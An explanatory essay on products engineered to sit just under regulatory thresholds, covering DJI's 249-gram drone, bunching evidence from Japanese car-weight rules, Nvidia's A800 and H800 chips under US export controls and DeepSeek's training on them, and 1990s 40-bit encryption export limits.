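# Products Designed to Fall Just Below Regulatory Performance Limits

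## What it means to design a product just below a legal limit

In October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI released the Mavic Mini, a 249-gram camera drone. Murison (2019) reported in *DJI's Mavic Mini is So Small You Don't Have to Register It* that the company had designed it to stay under the weight at which owners must register their drones. In the United States that weight is 250 grams for drones flown only for recreation, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *How to Register Your Drone*.

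The Mavic Mini is a sub-threshold product, which means its maker deliberately designed it to fall just below a threshold. A threshold, or limit, is the value at which legal duties begin. The property being measured is the control parameter, which is weight for the Mavic Mini but in other rules may be the speed of a chip, the range of a missile or the length of an encryption key. Regulators seldom care about the control parameter for its own sake. They use it as a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Weight is a proxy in drone rules because a heavier drone does more damage to a person it falls on.

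How much a sub-threshold product matters depends on how well the regulated parameter tracks the danger. A 249-gram drone is nearly as dangerous as a 250-gram one but less dangerous than a 400-gram one, so a limit that pushes makers from 400 grams down to 249 still reduces the danger. The rule fails, even if every firm obeys it, when makers hold the parameter down but keep whatever made the product dangerous.

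### Why regulators use numbers

A legislature could forbid the sale of "unreasonably dangerous" drones without setting a numerical limit, and leave a court to decide after an accident what the phrase meant. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules, whose content is set before people act, from standards like this one, whose content is set only afterward.

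Kaplow first compares rules and standards by their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer before any case arises. Standards cost more to use, both for the person deciding how to act and for the official or judge who later judges what that person did. Rules therefore suit conduct that recurs often. Suppose a rule costs $1 million to draft and $100 to apply to each product, while a standard costs $200,000 to draft and $2,100 to apply. The rule costs $800,000 more to draft but saves $2,000 per product, so it is cheaper once the agency has more than 400 products to judge. An export-control office or an aviation authority will pass that figure quickly, and most of the products it sees will be harmless.

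He also argues that when people can easily find out how a rule applies to something they are planning, they are more likely to follow it than they would be to follow a standard whose content they have to guess. This certainty is valuable to a manufacturer, which can weigh a prototype and know its legal position before paying for a factory. A customs officer can make the same check without training in aeronautics. Because the limit is the same for every firm, officials have little room to favour one over another.

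A regulator that sets a numerical limit gives up some fit between the rule and the harm it is meant to prevent. Any single number will be overinclusive, catching some products that do no harm, and underinclusive, missing some that do. A rule for aircraft over 250 grams covers a soft foam one of 260 grams but not a hard, fast one of 240 grams. Kaplow's point about behaviour makes this problem worse. If firms follow a clear rule closely, they follow its mistakes too, and a firm that knows exactly where those mistakes lie can design products to exploit them. Under a vague standard, a cautious firm will keep some distance from wherever it thinks a court might draw the line, which gives some protection that a published number removes.

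Kaplow, in both the 1992 article and *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), separates the question of how finely a law distinguishes between cases from the question of when the law gets its content. A rule can be very detailed, listing weight, speed and blade material, and a standard can end up as blunt as any number if courts settle on a rough test for applying it. So a regulator who finds that a number fits badly can write a more detailed rule instead of abandoning numbers. A more detailed rule costs more to draft and test against, and each added parameter brings its own threshold.

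### Redesign, falsification, splitting and smuggling

People use words like "loophole" and "evasion" for several different acts, one of which is lawful redesign. For example, a country might ban the export of machines that run at 100 units of speed or more, and a manufacturer might build one that actually runs at 99 and describe it accurately. The machine will pass every inspection, so only a change in the rule can stop the sale.

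A manufacturer that builds a machine running at 120 and reports 99 has falsified a test result. The rule already forbids the sale, so it does not need to be amended. The regulator lacks reliable measurements, which independent testing would provide.

Splitting changes the transaction but not the machine. Suppose the country also lets buyers order restricted machines without a licence, up to a total of 500 units of speed per order. A buyer who wants twenty machines of 120 units can place five orders of four, each totalling 480 units. Whether this is legal depends on whether the law contains an aggregation rule, under which separate items or sites count together toward the threshold.

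Smugglers knowingly move a machine that is over the limit, using false papers or sending it through a third country. Customs officers and investigators can act against smuggling, whereas lowering the limit from 100 to 90 would only increase the number of machines worth smuggling.

Some cases are borderline. If a maker uses software to lock a machine capable of 120 to 99, and the buyer can remove the lock in an afternoon, the change is technically a lawful redesign but close to a falsified result in practice. The distinctions still matter, because a regulator who mistakes one act for another will choose an ineffective remedy. Tighter customs checks, for example, would not have affected a firm whose machine actually runs at 99.

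### Which products shrink

Let *T* be the threshold and *x* the performance the maker would choose if there were no rule. Let *v* be the profit the maker loses for each unit of performance it removes, and *F* the cost of exceeding the threshold. Reducing performance to the threshold costs *v*(*x* − *T*) and saves *F*, so the maker gains by doing so when *x* is less than *T* + *F*/*v*.

If the threshold is 100, each unit of performance is worth $20, and crossing the threshold costs $200 per item (in tax or licence expenses, for example), the break-even point is 110. Reducing a product designed for 104 to just under 100 costs slightly more than $80 and avoids the $200 charge. Reducing a product designed for 130 would cost more than $600, so its maker pays the charge instead. Makers therefore have a reason to reduce performance only if their product is designed for between 100 and about 110.

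The band widens when exceeding the limit means a sales ban rather than a fee. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 on each of the 100,000 machines it sells in a country every year, and the law there now bans sales of machines at 100 or above. *F* is then the entire $1,000, and the break-even point rises from 110 to 150. If designing the reduced version costs $10 million, or $100 a machine over a year's sales, the break-even point falls to 145. The firm can still sell the full version elsewhere, so it gives up performance only in the market where it would otherwise have no sales. Nvidia was in roughly this position when it built reduced AI chips for China.

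How far a firm will lower a product's control parameter to get below the limit depends heavily on *v*. If buyers hardly notice the parameter, *v* is small and the firm will lower it a long way. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, reach the same result in a more general model, in which a rule causes more distortion when firms can more easily change the property it depends on. The earlier research they review suggests that thresholds do not always have this effect. Sneeringer and Key (2011) found that livestock operations were staying small to remain under a size at which federal rules tighten. Becker and Henderson (2000), studying the US Clean Air Act, found that firms moved to counties with weaker controls, but found no evidence that firms had shrunk to qualify for the small-firm exemption. One plausible explanation is that a plant's output was too valuable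 to cut.

### Counting the products beside the line

If makers respond to these incentives, there should be too many products just on the favourable side of a threshold and too few just on the other side. Economists call this excess bunching. In his review *Bunching*, Kleven (2016) traces the method to research on taxation and links its recent spread to the growing availability of administrative data. He distinguishes two kinds of threshold, kinks and notches. At a kink, the slope of what a person or firm can obtain changes, as when a higher tax rate applies to each further dollar of income. The limits that produce sub-threshold products are notches, where the level itself jumps, as when one more gram brings a duty to register.

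To measure bunching, an analyst has to estimate how many products would be near the threshold if it had no effect. Analysts usually sort the products into narrow bins, exclude those near the threshold, and fit a smooth curve through the rest. They then use the curve to estimate the counts in the excluded bins. The excess is the actual count minus the estimated count. In the following invented example, 420 products fall into bins five units wide, and legal duties begin at 100.

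| Performance | Products counted | Products expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75–79 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 80–84 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| 85–89 | 52 | 52 | 0 |
| 90–94 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 80 | 44 | +36 |
| 100–104 | 10 | 40 | −30 |
| 105–109 | 30 | 36 | −6 |
| 110–114 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 115–119 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 120–124 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

Outside the range from 95 to 109, the counts fall by four from each bin to the next, so the "curve" here is a straight line. It predicts 44 products in the bin just under the threshold. The bin has 80, which is 36 more than expected and about 1.8 times the expected number. The two bins above the threshold are short by 30 and 6, which accounts for the whole excess. Thirty products moved down by about one bin and six by about two, an average reduction of just under six units.

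If the analyst had excluded only the bin containing the pile, the depleted bins from 100 to 109 would have lowered the line and made the excess look larger than it was. A sound estimate therefore has to make the excess in the pile equal the number of products missing from the rest of the distribution.

A second difficulty is the assumption that, without the legal limit, the number of products would vary smoothly across that value. Products can cluster for other reasons, such as customers favouring a standard size or several manufacturers buying the same component. The most convincing check is to see whether the cluster moves when the regulator changes the limit.

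### Evidence from cars

Japan's fuel-economy rules provided that check. They set a target for each car according to its weight, and the target drops in steps as weight increases. Under the schedule that applied to cars sold between 2001 and 2008, the target was 13 kilometres per litre for a car just under 1,520 kilograms and 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kilograms. Each company had to bring the average fuel economy of the cars it sold up to the average of their targets, so adding a few kilograms to a model just below a step made the requirement easier to meet. The favourable side of each step was therefore the heavier one, and the prediction is that cars gained weight.

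The regulator measures fuel consumption directly here, so weight is not a proxy for it, as weight is for risk in a drone rule. Ito and Sallee call this kind of rule attribute-based because compliance depends on a secondary property that the regulator is not trying to change. Regulators usually include such a property to ease the burden on the firms that would find a uniform target hardest to meet.

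Ito and Sallee obtained government records of every new model configuration sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between 1,100 and 1,700 a year, and sorted them by weight into 10-kilogram bins. They fitted a seventh-degree polynomial to the counts, leaving out the bins at the steps. Because the excess cars at each step must have come from lower weights, they returned them to the bins on the step immediately below, fitted the curve again, and repeated this until the results stopped changing. At 1,520 kilograms they found 285 more cars than the curve predicted, or 3.75 times the expected count. At 2,020 kilograms the count was 8.5 times the expected one. They estimate that about 10 percent of models had gained weight because of the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms, about a tenth of a car's weight.

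In 2009 the government introduced a new schedule with more and narrower steps, and the clusters of cars moved to the new steps. There was now an excess at 1,540 kilograms and a larger one at 1,660, where the count was about four times what the curve predicted. It is very hard to explain this shift by car buyers' tastes or the weight of some common component, since there was no reason for either to change by the same few kilograms as the regulations.

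Ito and Sallee's choices of method mostly lower the estimated weight gain. They assume that no car climbed more than one step, although their records of individual models suggest that some climbed two. Their results barely change with a simpler polynomial or a different assumption about which cars in the lower step had moved. They compare Japan's weight-based standard with a flat standard of equal strictness, under which firms might have made cars lighter to save fuel. The study therefore measures the effect of tying the target to weight, not the effect of regulating fuel economy at all.

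Heavier cars are more dangerous to people outside them. Using published estimates of that risk, Ito and Sallee also calculate that the added weight causes a loss of about $1 billion a year, with roughly a hundred additional deaths over the lifetime of each year's new cars. They present this as a back-of-the-envelope figure. Their records count models rather than sales, so the calculation assumes that the tenth of models that gained weight made up a tenth of cars sold. If those models sold badly, the true loss is lower. The rule was intended to save fuel, but it rewarded manufacturers for making cars heavier, and heavier cars burn more fuel.

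The Japanese evidence of intent is strong for the industry as a whole but weak for any particular car. The published figures imply that about 389 models sat in the bin at 1,520 kilograms over the eight years, where the curve predicts about 104. So nearly three-quarters of them were there because of the rule, and the rest would have been there anyway. The count doesn't show which models belong to which group, or how a given model came by its weight. An engineer may have added metal to reach the step, or a planner choosing between two sets of equipment may have picked the heavier because it happened to clear the step. The industry-wide evidence is enough for a regulator deciding whether to move a line, but a prosecutor who had to prove one company's intent would need its documents.

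The 2009 reform allowed Ito and Sallee to get somewhat closer to individual decisions. A subsidy of about $1,000 a car accompanied the new schedule, for any model that beat the target for its weight. Ito and Sallee matched 675 models across 2008 and 2012 and compared each one's weight and fuel economy in the two years. A manufacturer could qualify by improving fuel economy, adding weight to get an easier target, or combining the two, and its choice revealed which was cheaper. Unlike a snapshot of the whole market, this comparison shows how specific cars were redesigned, though the firms' reasons still have to be inferred.

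The American evidence concerns steps in fuel economy itself. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, examined the Gas Guzzler Tax, a US federal tax on cars with poor fuel economy, and the fuel-economy labels that new cars must carry. A label that shows a rounded number creates a notch, because a car measured at 24.5 miles per gallon displays 25 and one measured at 24.4 displays 24. They found that automakers adjusted their ratings precisely, so that cars just qualified for the lower tax or the better label. To clear one of these steps, a car's fuel-economy rating has to improve at least slightly, whereas a Japanese car cleared a weight step by getting heavier, which worked against the policy's aim.

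"On paper" is a necessary qualification because a rating is the result of a test. A cluster of ratings just above a tax step is good evidence that manufacturers were aiming at the step, but it does not show how they reached it. They may have changed the car, found a more favourable way to test it, or misreported the result. The ratings would bunch in the same way in each case, so bunching alone cannot distinguish lawful redesign from falsified results. *Buenas Notches*, a survey of notches in tax and other policies, cites earlier work by Slemrod on a similar pattern in income tax. Americans who look up their tax in a printed table face narrow brackets. Incomes bunch within those brackets, and Slemrod took the bunching as a symptom of tax evasion. Smuggling would not show up as bunching, because smuggled goods keep their original specifications.

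A rule can also distort product design without causing bunching. Since 2012 the US fuel-economy standards have varied with a car's footprint, the area between its tyres, along a smooth slope with no steps. Manufacturers have no particular footprint to aim at, but every additional square foot still makes the target slightly easier. The incentive therefore applies to every car in the market, and the response is harder to see than it would be with steps. Whitefoot and Skerlos, in 2012 engineering estimates cited by Ito and Sallee, predicted that manufacturers would respond to tighter standards largely by making cars bigger.

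All of these methods also need data on many products. Ito and Sallee had more than a thousand models a year, but the three or four products that one firm sells near an export limit are too few to fit a curve. In a market that small, the evidence has to come from the product and its maker. Sometimes the maker explains the design, as DJI did when it published its reasons for building a 249-gram drone. Otherwise, the best evidence is the version of the product that the firm sells where the limit does not apply, because comparing the two shows which features the designers cut and which they left unchanged.

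## Finding the feature a designer will cut: the A800 and H800 chips

In 2022 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, began making the A800 for Chinese customers who could no longer buy its A100. In 2023 it offered them the H800 in place of the newer H100. In both cases Nvidia kept the chip's computing speed for AI work but slowed the link that carries data to other chips. The effect on buyers depends on what they use the link for.

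### What an AI chip does

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers, multiplies them by the parameters and adds up the results, billions of times over. In training, the computer also compares the model's prediction with the real text, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It then repeats this with the next batch of text.

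Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results. A general-purpose processor does a few of them at a time, while an AI chip has many simple arithmetic units working at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

A single chip has far too little memory to train a large model and is far too slow. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) trained a model called DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters, which would fill 671 gigabytes even at one byte each. The largest A800 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about 318 years on one chip.

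Developers therefore divide the work among hundreds or thousands of chips. They can give each chip different text and have the chips pool their corrections after every batch. They can give each chip different layers of the model, so that the text passes from chip to chip. They can also split individual multiplications between chips, which is called tensor parallelism and requires the chips to combine partial results several times in every layer.

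All of these methods require chips to exchange data, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data. Interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, can therefore matter as much as computing speed. Each of DeepSeek's servers holds eight chips, which communicate with each other over NVLink, Nvidia's own high-speed link, and with chips in other servers over InfiniBand, a slower network.

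### A rule with two conditions

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes US export controls, released a rule meant to limit China's military use of advanced computing (BIS, 2022). The rule added an entry for advanced AI chips, 3A090, to the export control list. Exporters needed a licence to send these chips to China, and BIS would refuse most applications by default. The entry covered only chips that met two conditions.

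The first was speed. A chip can work with long numbers, which are more precise, or with short ones, which it processes faster. Halving the length, which is measured in bits, usually doubles the number of operations per second. To put the different lengths on one scale, BIS multiplied the bit length by the speed in trillions of operations per second, and it set the threshold at 4,800. A chip reached this with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. The exporter had to use the highest speed the manufacturer claimed in any manual or brochure, but could ignore the higher speeds some chips reach by skipping zeros. BIS later called a very similar measure "total processing performance".

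The second condition was an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, for incoming and outgoing data combined. This total covered all of a chip's connections except those to its working memory, so BIS set no limit on memory bandwidth, which became important with a later Nvidia chip, the H20. The rule also covered any chip that someone could program to reach 600 GB/s, so slowing a chip with a software lock that the buyer could remove would not have exempted it.

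Kendler (2022), the official in charge of export administration at BIS, said in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the agency had drawn its rules narrowly, to cover the items of greatest concern and disrupt trade as little as possible. Requiring chips to meet both the speed and interconnect conditions served that aim, because some gaming chips are very fast but have little need to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, for example, exceeds the speed threshold of 4,800, according to CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University. The interconnect condition kept chips like that out of the rule.

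### The four chips against the test

Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, just over the speed threshold. The chip's NVLink bandwidth is 600 GB/s, exactly the interconnect threshold, so the A100 met both conditions. For the A800, Nvidia lowered the NVLink bandwidth to 400 GB/s. The hardware news site Notebookcheck reported that specification lists from a Chinese company showed the A800 with the same computing speed and memory as the A100.

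Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), engineers who used the H800, give the best figures for it in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*. They describe it as similar to the H100, except that Nvidia had reduced its speed at 64-bit arithmetic and cut its NVLink bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. They report that their chips averaged 432 trillion operations a second in training, or 43.73 percent of the 16-bit maximum, which implies a maximum of about 988 trillion. Multiplying 988 by the bit length, 16, gives about 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

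| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Speed × 16 | NVLink bandwidth (GB/s) | Covered by the October 2022 entry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 988 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 988 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

DeepSeek, which ran a cluster of 2,048 H800s and designed its software around the link, reported the figure of 400 GB/s. Its publications also give 200 GB/s, which counts data moving in only one direction, and 160 GB/s, which is what the chips achieve in practice. The rule's 600 GB/s threshold included both directions, so 400 is the comparable figure.

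The reduction in 64-bit speed barely affected AI developers, who train models mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Scientists use 64-bit numbers in simulations where small rounding errors would build up. The slower link alone took the H800 out of 3A090, so Nvidia presumably made this second cut with other US rules in mind, such as the supercomputer controls, which measure speed at 64 bits.

Intel also reduced the link speed when it modified its Gaudi2, a competing AI chip. The standard Gaudi2 has 24 Ethernet ports of 100 gigabits per second each, which carry 600 GB/s in total, counting both directions. The version that Intel launched in China in July 2023 has 21 ports, which carry 525 GB/s. The 600 GB/s limit also counted a chip's connection to the server's main processor, so this version was less than 75 GB/s below it.

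### Failing the cheaper condition

When a rule covers only products that meet two conditions, a designer can escape it by failing either one, and will cut the feature that buyers value less. The choice was easy for the H100 because Nvidia would have had to remove about 70 percent of the chip's speed to get below 4,800, but only a little over a third of its NVLink bandwidth to get below 600.

The first section gave the cost of reducing a product to a threshold as *v*(*x* − *T*), the value of each unit of performance times the number of units removed. With two parameters there are two such costs. If the rule joins its conditions with "and", the designer can escape it by reducing either parameter, and so bears only the smaller cost. If the rule joins them with "or", meeting either condition brings a chip under control, so the designer has to reduce both parameters and bear both costs. Suppose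 that slowing the link lowers what a buyer will pay for a chip by $1,500 and cutting the speed lowers it by $15,000. Escaping the "and" rule then costs $1,500 per chip, and escaping the "or" rule costs $16,500. But the "or" rule would also cover every fast gaming chip, so a regulator might prefer "and" even though it is easier to escape.

The A100 is a less obvious case. Its computing speed was only about 4 percent above the level at which it would have escaped the rule, so for that one chip, trimming the speed looks like the smaller sacrifice. Nvidia instead cut the bandwidth of its NVLink connection by a third, probably because it was already preparing the H100. A speed cut would have held Nvidia's products for China at roughly the A100's level for as long as the rule lasted, whereas a slower link could keep any successor outside the rule however fast it became. The H800 computed about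 3.2 times as fast as the A800, with an NVLink connection no faster.

### From a letter in August to a chip by November

Nvidia knew the form of the test before BIS published it. According to a company securities filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the US government imposed a licence requirement on exports of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia on 26 August 2022, effective immediately. Converge Digest's *U.S. blocks shipments of NVIDIA’s A100 and H100 to China, Russia* (2022) reports that the requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate both reached thresholds roughly equal to the A100's. Because a future chip had to reach both thresholds to be covered, Nvidia could start work on one that stayed below one of them.

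Nvidia had good reason to hurry, as it had warned that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, Fortune (2022) reported. Its competitor AMD disclosed a similar order covering its MI250 chip. Mainland China had supplied 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2022 financial year, according to TechNode (2022). TechNode also cites a Chinese report from late September that Nvidia was looking at alternatives to offer its customers in China. BIS released its general rule on 7 October, and 3A090 took effect on 21 October.

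Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November. Caixin's *Nvidia to Sell New Chip in China* (2022) carried the company's statement that the chip had gone into production in the third quarter and "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, which addresses the rule's wording about programmable chips. Production began before BIS published the rule if Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, but may have begun shortly afterwards if it meant its own financial quarter, which ran to the end of October.

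On either reading, Nvidia was making the A800 within about nine weeks of receiving the letter. Designing and manufacturing a new chip takes far longer than that, so the A800 was almost certainly an A100 with part of its link disabled. CSET notes that manufacturers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging. This kind of redesign costs the maker very little, so in the first section's model even a small market can justify a sub-threshold version.

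### When a slower link delays training

The H800's link is 2.25 times slower than the H100's, but training may slow by a smaller factor. Let *C* be the time the chips spend computing on each batch of text, and *M* the time an H100's link takes to move the data for that batch. An H800's link takes 2.25*M*. If the chips stop computing while data are moving, the total time per batch rises from *C* + *M* to *C* + 2.25*M*. If the chips compute and move data at the same time, the total is the longer of the two times, so the slower link adds nothing unless 2.25*M* exceeds *C*.

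The table gives invented examples in which computing takes 100 milliseconds per batch.

| Time to move data on the H100 | H100 to H800, taking turns | H100 to H800, fully overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 120 to 145 ms (21% longer) | 100 to 100 ms (no change) |
| 40 ms | 140 to 190 ms (36% longer) | 100 to 100 ms (no change) |
| 60 ms | 160 to 235 ms (47% longer) | 100 to 135 ms (35% longer) |
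| 100 ms | 200 to 325 ms (63% longer) | 100 to 225 ms (125% longer) |

With full overlap, the slower link adds no time as long as the H100 would need less than about 44 milliseconds to move the data. Above that level the slowdown grows quickly, reaching the full factor of 2.25 when the H100 would take as long to move the data as to compute. A developer with H800s therefore needs to keep the amount of data small and move it while the chips are computing.

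Real training falls short of perfect overlap because some calculations cannot start until data arrive. On the other hand, the table assumes that all the data cross NVLink, the link that Nvidia slowed. In a large cluster, much of the data must also cross the network between servers, where the H800 had no disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues put that network at 50 GB/s per chip in each direction, compared with 200 GB/s for the reduced NVLink, so even after the cut a chip could send data about four times as fast within its own server as to another server.

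### How DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented test of what developers could do with the H800. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters belong to separate blocks called experts. Most layers have one shared expert that processes every token (a word or part of a word) and 256 others, from which the model selects eight for each token. Each token therefore uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly had to send each token's data to its experts and back.

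DeepSeek found that these transfers took about as long as the computation. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have been idle about half the time. The engineers' main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe, which divides each batch into small pieces and feeds them into the chain of chips from both ends. The chips compute on one piece while the data for another are in transit. DeepSeek reports that DualPipe could overlap the transfers completely with computation, but it requires keeping two copies of the model's parameters in memory.

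The engineers also reduced the traffic between servers. A token with eight experts in eight servers would have to cross the network eight times, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each server, and NVLink then passed it to the right chips inside. DeepSeek also sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which halved the data sent in that direction.

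The engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because of the limited NVLink bandwidth, according to Zhao and colleagues. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more of the model's working data, so the engineers saved memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processor units to handling communication. If those 20 would otherwise have computed at full efficiency, losing them would make the computation take about 18 percent longer. The slower link probably caused less of a slowdown than that, because an H100 cluster running the same model would also need some units to pass data between the network and NVLink.

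The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished model performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the leading American models at the time. The chips averaged about 44 percent of their maximum speed, which suggests that the link did not leave them idle for most of the run. That percentage somewhat overstates how fully the chips were used, because Zhao and colleagues calculated it against the 16-bit maximum, although DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, where the chip is up to twice as fast.

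DeepSeek did not train the same model on H100s, so its results don't show exactly how much training speed it lost to the slower link. The results do show that a capable team could train a leading model of the period on chips that the 2022 rule allowed. But DeepSeek had designed the model to suit those chips, and a developer that relied on tensor parallelism would have lost more speed.

### Was the engineering a cost of the rule?

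More than a year before DeepSeek-V3 appeared, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already concluded in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It said it had drawn on open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community. BIS did not name the chips, but CSET connects the finding to the chips Nvidia had developed for China, which it describes as legal. The same rule dropped interconnect bandwidth from the test and added performance density, a measure of speed per unit of chip area.

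A defender of the 2022 rule could answer that DeepSeek's result makes the H800 look better than it was. The engineers had to write their own communication software, restrict where the model could send its tokens, and give up a standard way of dividing the work. Zhao and colleagues themselves call the reduction in bandwidth significant and say it is a challenge for demanding workloads. The widely quoted training cost of $5.576 million covers only chip time at an assumed $2 an hour and leaves out earlier research and experiments. If other Chinese developers lacked engineers as good as DeepSeek's, the slower link may have held them back much more.

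This is partly right, but the rule did not cause all of the effort. DeepSeek attributes most of the communication burden to sending tokens between servers, which depends on a network that Nvidia had not slowed. It also reports that DualPipe improves efficiency even when communication is light, so a team with H100s would have had reason to develop something like it. Software also largely needs to be developed only once. DeepSeek released its communication library, DeepEP, for anyone to use, which spares other developers at least part of the work. A second firm may need only a few weeks for a workaround that took the first a year.

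A better argument for controlling bandwidth is that it can limit how fast a trained model responds to users. A mixture-of-experts model has to move data between experts for every token it produces. Zhao and colleagues calculate that DeepSeek-V3 could produce at most 67 tokens per second for a user over a 50 GB/s network. On a later Nvidia system that connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s each, the limit would be about 1,200. Both figures are theoretical maximums, and the second is for a product newer than the H100. Still, they indicate that bandwidth was a relevant property for BIS to consider. Its mistake was to exempt any chip with a slow enough link, however fast the chip itself was.

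DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to "policy and regulatory constraints" without specifying which ones. Whatever the cause, DeepSeek could use software to work around the slower link in each chip more easily than to make up for the chips it did not have.

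## Checking whether a limit still matches the harm: 40-bit encryption

Nvidia's A800 and H800 complied with an export rule but still gave Chinese developers much of what American officials wanted to keep from them. In the 1990s, American software companies also designed products to fit just inside an export limit, but in that case the government wanted them to. The limit applied to encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies could export software with a 40-bit key after a quick review, because intelligence officials worried mainly about stronger encryption. The risk fell on the software's users, because every year more outsiders had enough computing power to find a 40-bit key.

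### Counting the possible keys

An encryption key is a number, and its length is the number of binary digits, or bits, it contains. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker who knows of no weakness in the cipher, the procedure that scrambles the message, can still try one key after another until the message becomes readable. In this exhaustive, or brute-force, search, the attacker finds the right key after trying about half the possible keys on average.

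A longer key can add almost no work for the user. Metzger (1995), in *SSL message broken*, pointed out that RC4, the cipher in Netscape's web browser, ran equally fast with a key of any length. Each added bit, however, doubles the attacker's work, so moving from 40 bits to 56 makes the search 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as long.

Key length is thus a fairly good proxy, at any given time, for how hard a message is to read without the key. But the time a key search takes also depends on computer speed, so a limit fixed at 40 bits allows less protection as computers get faster.

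### The fast track of 1992

American law classed encryption software as a munition, and companies needed State Department approval to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, strongly influenced the decision. On 17 July 1992, the Bush administration agreed with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, to loosen the controls, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992).

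The terms appear in the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), part of a two-year study for Congress. Mass-market software qualified if it used RC4 or a related cipher, RC2, with a 40-bit key. A second limit, of 512 bits, applied to the longer keys that two computers use to agree on a secret key. The software had to prevent users and other programs from changing either length. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key. The product passed if the encrypted result the company returned matched the known answer.

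Applicants got an answer in 7 or 14 days, according to *Netscape Wants MS to Weaken IE's SSL/RSA Handshake for Export*, a message by the security consultant Eric Rescorla (EKR, 1998). He recalled that developers widely understood the two key lengths as fixed limits, although no official ever said so. A company could apply to export stronger encryption, but the process had no deadline, officials often gave no reasons for a refusal, and no independent body heard appeals. One firm told the National Research Council that it had waited more than a year for a licence its government contacts had described as a rubber stamp.

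A firm whose product exceeded the 40-bit threshold could lose its foreign sales, and it could not predict whether that would happen. Many developers designed their products to use 40-bit keys, the longest the threshold allowed. According to the National Research Council, some smaller companies left encryption out of their products because they feared the rules.

Senior officials told the committee that they expected encryption to reduce what the intelligence agencies could read in the long run, and that the controls were meant to delay this. They said the licensing process also gave them a detailed view of what companies were developing. Neither purpose explains why the limit was set at 40 bits. The committee could find no analysis behind the figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

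The 40-bit limit looked weak from the start. In 1992, Garfinkel reported in *NSA allows encryption* an estimate that a computer executing 100 million instructions a second could break a 40-bit message in a year. An executive at the computer maker NeXT said a few hundred of the company's workstations could break one in a day. The agreement still barred companies from exporting mass-market software that used the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES), which had a 56-bit key.

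For ciphers outside the fast track, the NSA could insist on fewer than 40 bits. In *40-bit rc2/4*, Johnson (1997) wrote that when he tried to export a program called Quicrypt, the agency would not approve more than 32 bits. His cipher took slightly longer than RC4 to prepare each key, which slows an exhaustive search, and he suspected that the NSA had built special hardware for RC4 but none for his cipher. Eight bits change the number of possible keys by a factor of 256, so the slower preparation explains only a little of the difference. Still, the case shows why it made sense for the rule to name specific ciphers. Searching all keys of a given length can take more work for one cipher than another, so key length is a better measure of that work when the cipher is fixed.

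### How Netscape and Lotus built to 40 bits

The export edition of Netscape's browser created a 128-bit key but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, which left 40 for an eavesdropper to find. Judged by key length, the browser would have been far above the limit, so the limit had to apply to the number of secret bits. The revealed bits probably still had some use. They changed with each connection, so an attacker could not prepare a single table of results for all 1.1 trillion keys and use it against everyone.

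Lotus, which IBM owned, sold a program called Notes for sharing documents and messages. In January 1996 it released an international edition that was harder for most attackers to break than 40-bit encryption, but no harder for the US government. Kaufman (1996) explains the method in *Differential Workfactor Cryptography*. Notes chose a 64-bit key for each message, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key supplied by the US government, and attached the result to the message. Only the government had the matching private key needed to decrypt those 24 bits, so it had to search for only the other 40. Everyone else had to search for all 64, which took 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, times as much work.

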